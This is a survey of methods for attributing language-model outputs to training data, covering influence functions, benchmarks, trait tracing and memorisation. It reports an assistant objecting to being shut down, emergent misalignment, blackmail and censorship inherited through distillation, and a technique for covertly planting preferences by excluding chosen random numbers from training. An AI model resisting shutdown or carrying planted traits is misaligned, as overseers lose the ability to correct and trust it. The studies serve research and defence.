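About 99.4% of random halves of the training data contain at least five of the 20 documents, which is enough to teach the fact. In a test with 100 halves, all or nearly all of the models trained on them would know the fact, and the remaining variation between models would be mostly chance. A method that found all 20 sources might then score no better than one that found none. The LDS also measures how well a method ranks whole subsets, so it is weak evidence of whether the method's top ten documents are right.

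### Grammar and facts in small language models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods using both known sources and retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. For each property they studied, they also trained a model without the sentences that contained it. When only the model trained on the full data answered a query correctly, they checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly.

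Four of the properties were grammatical patterns. One involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct but "I'm playing anymore" is not. Removing the sentences with this pattern cut the largest model's accuracy on such pairs from 86% to 54%.

Removing the sentences that supported facts had a much smaller effect. For these tests, Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a fact as supported if at least ten sentences mentioned both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They removed all such sentences, along with sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. Accuracy on supported facts fell by 3.7 points from 18.8% in the model trained on general text, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% in the Wikipedia model. The search for names may have missed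 some supporting sentences, and the models may have inferred other answers from related facts.

The net change also hides many gains and losses. Filtering caused the model trained on general text to lose 52 of 601 supported facts. A net fall of 3.7 points is about 22 facts, so the filtered model must have gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone, the model can give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the losses and gains may be due to chance.

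The influence methods were also much better at finding some properties than others. The highest precision in the top ten was:

| Property | Precision |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore", and word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on general text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

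To get these results, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. An auditor who doesn't know the correct answer can't do this. For "himself" and "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct version alone was not enough.

Of the top ten sentences K-FAC found for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the fact's entities, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

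Some of these apparent mistakes may be real influences. A sentence that mentions only Paris could make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers removed sentences they had chosen in advance before retraining, not the ones that K-FAC ranked highest.

### Recall falls as sources multiply

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and varied one property of the data at a time. One task taught the model newly named functions that each returned a fixed value. Another taught rules for sending objects to different queues, such as a rule for stalled vehicles. The test questions used a format that appeared in none of the source documents.

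The researchers measured recall as the share of a fact's N sources that ranked among the top N documents. With 50 facts, random ranking would score 0.02. On the function task, going from 1 to 50 documents per fact cut TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods never got above 0.35. Adding distractor documents in the same format as the questions but about other functions cut TRAK's recall to almost zero. On the rules task, no gradient-based method got above 0.32.

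If a fact has 50 sources, each may well matter less than a single source would. But documents about other facts should matter even less, so the true sources should still rank at the top. BM25 did well in all these settings, which shows that the documents contained enough information to identify the true sources.

### Dilution and the log-odds correction

An irrelevant document can outrank the source of a fact, partly because a document's score is an average over its tokens and only a few of them may state the fact. Yu and colleagues call this dilution. Suppose a source has 100 tokens, two of which have an influence score of 3 while the rest score 0. Its average is 0.06, so an irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.1 ranks higher. Averaging only the top two tokens of each document gives the source a score of 3 and the irrelevant document 0.1, so the source ranks higher.

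The usual loss makes this worse. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the loss is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

If the model has learnt a fact well, it may give the answer token in a source document a probability of 0.99. The factor (1 − p) in the gradient of that token's loss is then 0.01, compared with 0.8 for a token with a probability of 0.2. The surprising token therefore keeps 80 times as much of its weight as the token that states the fact. Log-odds gradients don't have this factor.

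Yu and colleagues tested both changes on the plain dot product of gradients, using the function task with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Recall was:

| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The starting value of 0.01 is no better than a random ranking would give. Across all settings, making both changes raised average recall by 35 points for TrackStar, by 72 points for the dot product, and by amounts in between for four other methods.

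In a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, deleting the largest number of top-ranked documents and retraining reduced factual accuracy by 8% with TRAK's usual ranking and by 40% with log-odds. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference, at most six points in either direction. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

Tests with planted facts and tests with retraining both support the log-odds correction, but how much selecting tokens helps depends on the data. Someone who selects tokens also has to decide how many to keep, usually without knowing the true sources. All of these tests used fine-tuning and one-token answers, so the gains may not carry over to long outputs or to a model's original training.

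### A negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. They tested whether influence methods could find training examples of the same kind as a query, such as harmful answers, sentences expressing the same emotion or prompts with the same hidden trigger phrase. They compared these methods with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how close their final hidden states are to the query's.

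When half of the 40 training examples were harmful, the influence methods ranked a harmful one first for at least 92.5% of harmful queries on Llama 2. When only 20 of 250 examples were harmful, that rate fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, below the 8% expected by chance, while representation similarity still ranked a harmful example first for 97.7% of the queries.

Li and colleagues suggest three causes:

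- Approximation error. If the curvature is close to zero in most directions, damping dominates and the method behaves like a plain dot product.
- Uncertain convergence. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has reached the minimum that the formula assumes, and accuracy was unstable between checkpoints.
- A mismatch between weights and behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples moved Llama 2's weights by about 0.13 and hardly affected its safety. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them by the same distance, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by about 91 points.

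The first two causes fit the known weaknesses of the formula. The third is less convincing, because an influence score depends on the direction the weights move as well as the distance, so two movements of the same distance can have very different scores.

The test also favours representation similarity, because it counts an example as influential if it belongs to the same category as the query. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning models on the examples that each method chose. The examples chosen by representation similarity worked better on two of three datasets. Li and colleagues tested plain gradient products, LiSSA and a faster approximation called DataInf, but not EK-FAC. Their result is good evidence against using these methods to find harmful fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show that all influence functions fail on language models.

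### Safe examples that look harmful

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, filtering out unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. For choosing pre-training data, a simple classifier that rates how educational a text is did about as well as or better than the best attribution method.

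In the filtering task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples were mixed with 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version also included safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The scores below are averages over three datasets, and a score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one:

| Method | Harmless examples only | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
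| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Representation similarity lost much of its advantage when the harmless data resembled the harmful data. Li and colleagues took their harmless examples from ordinary instructions, such as how to recycle paper, so their test may have made this method look more reliable than it is. A safety classifier is the better tool for someone who only wants to remove unsafe text.

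### Why word search sometimes wins

BM25 works well when a question and its source share rare words, as in the function task, where the function's name appeared in both. It does worse when the wording changes. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply after paraphrasing, and that its second-ranked result for one query contradicted the statement it was supposed to support.

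Jiao and colleagues reduced the shared wording by replacing a name in the supporting documents with a related but wrong one, such as Google for Microsoft, so the model learnt a false fact. Across three models, BM25's recall in the top 50 documents was 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.49 to 0.63 for gradient similarity.

Many benchmarks also define the right answer in a way that favors BM25. If any sentence that states the fact counts as a true source, the true sources will usually contain the names in the query, which BM25 matches. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) argues that BM25 is good at finding related facts but does not explain why a model gets an answer wrong.

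When an attribution method does worse than BM25, it may have failed, or it may be measuring something else. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the gap was mostly due to failure, because the planted documents were the only source of each fact and correcting the scores was enough to find many more of them. With real facts, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the documents that state a fact may differ from those that made the model more likely to give the answer.

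Retraining can distinguish between these explanations. If removing BM25's top documents changes the answer more than removing the same number chosen by an attribution method, the attribution method has failed to find the most influential documents. Someone who only wants documents that support a statement doesn't need an influence score and can use BM25, which takes much less compute.

### Disagreement between methods

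In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods with one another, without testing which was right. The methods used gradients, the model's hidden states or attention, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion weights on five datasets, then used each method to score 1,000 documents per model and dataset.

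Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task on which guessing is right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for text embeddings paired with shared words. The pattern was similar across models.

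Even these figures can overstate agreement. The test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule can reverse a method's ranking. Two exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as a perfect match. This may explain why gradient methods with and without the Hessian predicted each other well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average.

When attribution methods disagree, a list of influential documents from one method is weak evidence by itself. The disagreement does not show which method is wrong, since each may measure something different. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make.

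### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Some removal tests on fine-tuning data have had surprisingly weak effects. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove habits such as bold formatting and telling users "your feelings are valid" from OLMo models by filtering out the examples that showed them and retraining. Most of the habits changed little. A reader of their post reported a quick replication in which removing bold text from the right examples did help, so the result for that habit remains uncertain.

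In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence functions choose the wrong examples or whether deletion is a poor way to use them. They studied how often four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained the models after each change.

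Deleting or doubling the attributed examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to either decline or attempt a reply moved the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, generally more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The scores on one safety test, HarmBench, where higher is safer, were:

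| Change to the training data | Examples that should encourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that should encourage refusal, according to the ranking, did slightly less damage than deleting random ones, but rewriting them did much more damage than rewriting random ones. The ranking therefore identified good examples to rewrite in order to change the model's behaviour.

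Rewriting training examples did not identify where the original behaviour came from. The model learns something new from a rewritten example, so the effect of rewriting is weak evidence of what it learnt from the original. Deletion is the relevant test for a claim about the source of a behaviour, and here it gave little support. This may be because many other examples teach the same behaviour, or because the model had already learnt it before fine-tuning.

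### Judging a published claim

These questions help in judging a claim that certain training examples caused an output or behaviour:

- Does the claim concern documents that state the same thing as the output, or documents that changed it? Text search can be enough for the first, but the second needs evidence about the model.
- Did anyone retrain without the examples? If so, was the effect larger than after removing the same number of random examples, or the same number chosen by BM25?
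- How many training runs does the comparison use, and is the effect larger than the variation between them?
- Did the training data contain paraphrases of the sources, and look-alikes that a method could mistake for them?
- Was the method tested on the kind of training in question? Success in fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is limited evidence about pre-training on trillions of tokens.
- Did the researchers choose the method before they saw its results, and does a method from another family point to the same examples?

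## What attribution has shown about large language models

Retraining a language model with billions of weights to test the effect of a single document is too expensive, so most of what researchers know about the sources of such a model's answers comes from influence scores. A single score is weak evidence about a document's influence, but patterns across many queries are more informative because they can show which kinds of text influence answers and how many documents contribute to them.

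### The first study of large models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Their queries included simple facts, famous quotations, word problems, computer code, translations and conversations in which an AI assistant talked like a dangerous machine. For most of their results, they scored at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, a small part of the training data.

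Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, but Grosse and colleagues traced them using models that had not been fine-tuned. Their results therefore concern how such an answer became possible, not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another.

Influence was spread unevenly across many passages. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages held 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law. For a query in which the assistant objected to being shut down, passages with twice the score were about one-fifth as common.

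Even the top passages had small effects. A score of 1 means adding another copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7. In the 52-billion-weight model, scores above 0.1 (an 11% rise in probability) were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a passage scoring above 1. Suppose training had to raise an answer's probability by a factor of e⁵⁰, which is plausible for a few sentences. If effects added up, that would take 500 passages with scores of 0.1.

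The sample probably missed the most influential passages. If the power law for the shutdown query held throughout a training set 100 times larger than the sample, the top score would be about 7.5 times as high. A top score of 0.1 would become 0.75, still a small part of the answer. Anthropic concludes that influence follows a power law but is "still diffuse".

### Shared words or shared meaning

Later papers disagree about whether this study found that influential passages resemble the query in wording or in meaning. The paper reports both, and the main difference is the size of the model. These are some of the influential passages it shows:

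| Query | 810 million weights | 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant objects to being shut down | News about a government with "no right to continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal is sorry that the crew can't stay |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips in a lift accident | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
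| A search algorithm with variables named A, B and C | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |
| A comic account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | Political satire about Brexit |

Language also mattered less in larger models. The researchers took the ten English passages with the most influence on the shutdown query and translated the query into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

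There are exceptions. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. For famous quotations, the top 100 passages contained nearly identical text at every model size.

Which passages score highest also depends on the layers used. When Grosse and colleagues calculated scores from only the lower or upper third of the largest model's layers, the top passages shared phrases with the query. With only the middle third, the top passages tended to share its themes. For the inflation query, the passage that scored highest in the middle third discussed trade deficits and consumer confidence without naming the Consumer Price Index, which was the answer.

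Influence on quotations and simple facts was concentrated in the upper layers, and influence on mathematics, code and translation in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing had suggested that facts are stored in the middle layers. Both results can be right, because gradient overlap in a layer does not show that the layer stores the fact.

The published examples make the pattern look tidier than it was. Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, and they sometimes showed the second, third or fourth most influential passage instead of the first. They don't know whether the omitted passages were errors or real influences. Crowdworkers who read the top passages found most of them relevant, though.

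The passages that most influenced the alarming answers suggest imitation. For the largest model, they were mostly science fiction and articles about AI risk. Grosse and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the model was not planning to protect itself. If a model had learnt to plan from very many examples, no single one would rank highly, so a list of top passages cannot rule planning out.

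### Sensitivity to word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote sentences about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of an invented country. Sentences that ended with his name strongly influenced a query in the same order, even when the wording varied. The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had much less influence. Removing everything about the presidency from it did not change its influence, so the influence it did have came from the name alone.

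The same effect appeared in translation. A passage that alternated English sentences with their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. When the Mandarin came first in each pair, the passage scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model uses its lower layers to process words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. If so, training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would change how the model reads the name, but not how it produces it. A document can therefore state a fact clearly and still have little influence on the model's answer to a question that asks for the fact in the reverse order. However, influence functions describe small changes around the final weights, and a full training run might connect the two directions in a way they don't capture.

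### Reasoning and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the training documents that influenced factual answers with those that influenced answers to simple mathematics. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and used EK-FAC to score 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

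The 500 highest-ranked documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions given to the smaller model and 30% of those given to the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For mathematics, the researchers found answers in the top 500 to only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's.

The sample contained some of the missing answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found documents with at least one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents ranked lower.

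Highly ranked documents often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, even though the questions used different numbers. Influence scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated.

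Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learnt procedures from many examples rather than looking up answers. They tried control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Most of these showed no such correlation, so similar wording is not the main explanation, though shared formatting accounted for some of the correlation.

A typical document had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer. Yet in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematics. Both can be true. If three documents score 4, 3 and 3 for a factual question, and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for a mathematical one, each document has less influence on the mathematical answer, but the top one holds 50% of the total instead of 40%. The difference in shares may also be noise, since the top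 document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

Another possible explanation is that mathematical answers depend on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and the same ones mattered for many questions. Their argument is good for slopes and subtraction, which are common in ordinary text, but it hardly applies to harder reasoning, where the useful documents may be rare. The study also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

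### Stating a fact and changing the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a model's entire training set instead of a sample. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, then used TrackStar to rank all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts. Storing the compressed gradients took 87 terabytes.

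The researchers judged the top ten passages for each fact in two ways. They used a separate language model to check whether each passage stated the fact. For each passage, they also trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

| Method | Facts with a passage in the top ten that states them | Average rise in the answer's probability |
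|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more. In another test, using Wikipedia sentences, training on a sentence known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

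Many of TrackStar's passages supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that the writer was born in Amsterdam. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about another person named Alemayehu, which may have helped the model guess an Ethiopian city. Other passages, such as a web page that repeated "this entry is only available in English", made an answer more common. Some were probably errors, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about games and comics.

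The extra training step favours TrackStar, because gradient methods estimate something that closely approximates the effect of such a step. It also measures what a finished model can still learn from a passage. If the model learnt a fact from a document early in training, another step on that document may change little, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with very common facts. The results therefore show that whether a passage states a fact is distinct from how much training on it changes the finished model, but they don't show that the documents stating a fact were unimportant when the model learnt it.

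The passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact being traced more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights and as they trained for longer. Larger and longer-trained models may rely more on explicit statements, or TrackStar may work better on them.

The researchers also traced 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because that answer was correct too. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the answer key listed Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. Most of the other passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and common associations. An engineer tracing an error may therefore find no document that contains it.

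### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

When a developer uses an influence function to learn why a model gave a flattering or malicious answer, the function may pick out training examples that influenced the answer's topic or wording rather than its flattery or malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait.

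An ordinary influence score is qᵀH⁻¹g, where q is the gradient of the query's loss. Concept Influence replaces q with the gradient of v · a, where v is the trait's direction and a is the model's activations at one layer while it processes a test prompt. With the score's sign reversed, a high score means that training more on the example would strengthen the trait.

This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so the researchers also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. The vector filter takes the dot product of v and the activations for a training example. Projection difference takes the same dot product, then subtracts the dot product of v and the activations for the answer the model would have given by itself. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer produces the activations (2, 1) and the model's own answer produces (1.5, 1.25). The vector filter gives 2.0, but projection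 difference gives only 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1. The trait is almost as strong in the model's own answer as in the training answer, so training on the example should change little.

For 1,000 training examples, the times were:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The vector filter was about 20 times as fast as the influence function. The real gap is larger, because these times exclude estimating the curvature, which the shortcuts don't need.

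Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each training set was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence worked best on all four sets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make the model behave worse than training on the whole set.

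The shortcuts did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did, but were much less reliable when the two differed. With the mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum has no obviously evil content, so the activations it produces may barely point in the "evil" direction even if training on it makes the model worse. The full version of Concept Influence held up better because it estimates what training would do.

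The vector filter did best on a real set of conversations written by volunteers. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data. Its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3, a small difference on a scale of 0 to 100. The vector filter is a sensible first pass over a large dataset when the harmful examples probably look harmful, but Concept Influence is safer when they may not.

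### Tracing a part of the model

The query can also be the behaviour of one component. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. After the name "Zorald Pfaff" appears in a text, an induction head makes "Pfaff" more likely to follow the next "Zorald". The researchers calculated influence using only the head's own weights and replaced the query's loss with a measure of how well the head performed this function.

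They then tested the scores by retraining, which was possible because their models had only 14 to 160 million weights. They reran the part of training in which the heads develop, ignoring or repeating up to 10% of the training samples. Ignoring the most influential samples delayed the heads' development, and repeating them sped it up. Ignoring or repeating random samples had little effect. This is better causal evidence than most studies of original training data provide, although the models were tiny. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the researchers only inspected the top samples.

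Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they affected when the heads appeared more than whether they did. Models trained without these samples eventually developed heads about as strong as those in other models. In another test, the heads kept improving even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples for a while.

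When induction heads developed faster, the models also became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support this ability. But repetitive training data could also improve the ability in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that hidden factors may contribute.

### Traits that no single document shows

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student can pick up traits that no reader would notice in those answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, researchers told a teacher model to love owls and then had it write only sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, the student was much more likely to say that it preferred owls. The paper reports that this happens only when the teacher and the student started from the same base model, so the effect depends on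 the model as well as the text.

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes an experiment with no teacher model. Long and Paulo generated lists of random numbers and estimated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal. They then trained the model on the same lists but excluded selected numbers from the loss. Excluding numbers that reduced its preference for elephants, for example, could make the model more likely to choose elephants. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between copies trained with different random seeds. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why the effect occurs. If the result holds up, nobody could identify the influential numbers by reading the data, because their effect is specific to one model.

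Traits can also pass through more ordinary answers. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits 1* shows that students can inherit negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship from a teacher. Filtering out the documents that obviously show the trait does not always stop this. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained students on answers from a model that made up justifications for choices it already favoured. The students learnt to do the same, even from questions where either choice was allowed.

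*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* proposes a possible explanation for why filtering fails. The student model may infer what kind of assistant would have written all the answers, then adopt that assistant's other traits. Each answer would then be weak evidence of what the assistant is like, and the answers left after filtering would still suggest the same assistant.

Ranking individual documents works poorly in such cases because each may contribute almost nothing. It can be more useful to ask what a model would learn from the whole dataset. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used datasets from a teacher with a planted trait and compared them with clean versions. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without needing it specified in advance. This could warn a developer about a dataset before anyone knows which documents are responsible,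 or when no small group of documents is responsible. But a planted trait is easier to identify than the mixture of habits a real teacher passes on, and identifying the trait does not show which documents to remove.

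## Finding and removing memorised text

Most training documents change a model's predictions too little to detect, but a model can reproduce a few of them almost word for word. A long, distinctive passage in an output could hardly have come from anywhere else, so these documents are the easiest to trace, but their text is much harder to remove from the model than to find.

### Memorisation and extraction

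A model has memorised a text if training has made it assign an unusually high probability to that exact sequence of words, or something very close to it. Extraction means deliberately prompting the model to reproduce the text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that memorisation is a property of the weights, and extraction is a way to detect it. A successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed one may only mean that the prompt was wrong.

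Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the words that follow. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures how often a model produces a passage as well as whether it can. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To have a 95% chance of reproducing 50 tokens, a model must assign each one a probability of about 99.9% on average. At 87% each, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

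Even a 0.1% probability, or one success in a thousand attempts, is strong evidence of memorisation. Lemley and Cooper cite tests on books that came out after the model's training, including sequels to books in the training data, where the probabilities were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A good guess at the author's style therefore cannot explain a probability as high as 0.1%.

The most extreme known case is the first Harry Potter book. Lemley, Cooper and their collaborators gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening, and the model generated nearly all 304 pages, with a 99.2% match to the original. Most differences were in formatting or British versus American spelling. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model named the book's main character but wrote a different story. Two earlier Llama models of similar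 size had memorised much less of the Harry Potter book, so a result for one book and one model is weak evidence about other books or models.

Duplication makes memorisation more likely, because every copy of a text pushes the weights in the same direction. For example, models often memorise the standard copyright notice, even from books they have otherwise not memorised. But duplication also makes it harder to attribute the memorisation to any single file.

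A private telephone number that appears only once in the training data is easy to trace if the model produces it, but the model is less likely to retain it than repeated text. Memorising rare examples can still be useful, because the model can't learn how to handle them from the rest of the data.

Nobody can check everything a large model has memorised. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 books in one collection took more than a year of processor time. Estimates of the share of training text that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the test.

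### Measuring memorisation in bits

Extraction is a poor measure of how much a model retains from a text. A model that can add will correctly answer a sum it has never seen, and a model may retain part of a passage without being able to recite it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression instead. If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard compression method can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p bits, so predictable text takes fewer bits.

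One method separates memorisation from general skill by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which represents what anyone could predict from knowing the language well. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 bits with the trained one. The difference, 140 bits, is the trained model's "unintended memorisation" of that passage. If the trained model needed more than 200 bits, the figure would be zero.

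Morris and colleagues then measured the maximum amount a model could memorise. They trained small GPT-type models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

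Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Dividing that equally among all the training tokens gives the most it could store per document on average:

| Training tokens | Bits per token | Bits per 1,000-token document |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 1.92 | 1,920 |
| 150 billion | 0.192 | 192 |
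| 1.5 trillion | 0.0192 | 19 |
| 15 trillion | 0.00192 | 1.9 |

With the full training set, the average document gets less than 2 bits of the model's capacity, about enough to record two coin tosses. The model can still memorise a few texts in full, because its capacity isn't divided equally among documents. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and the reference model needs 3 bits for each. Memorising the novel would take 300,000 bits, about one hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity.

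Morris and colleagues found the same decline with real text. They removed duplicates from a collection of web pages and trained models on samples of different sizes. As the samples grew, the models memorised less of each passage. With the largest samples, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than unseen passages, so generalisation explained all the remaining "extractions".

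They also tried to tell from a passage's loss whether it had been in the training data. Their formula, which they checked on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, predicts that this test does no better than guessing once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 1,875 tokens per weight. It may therefore be impossible even to tell from the finished model whether a typical document that appears once was in the training data.

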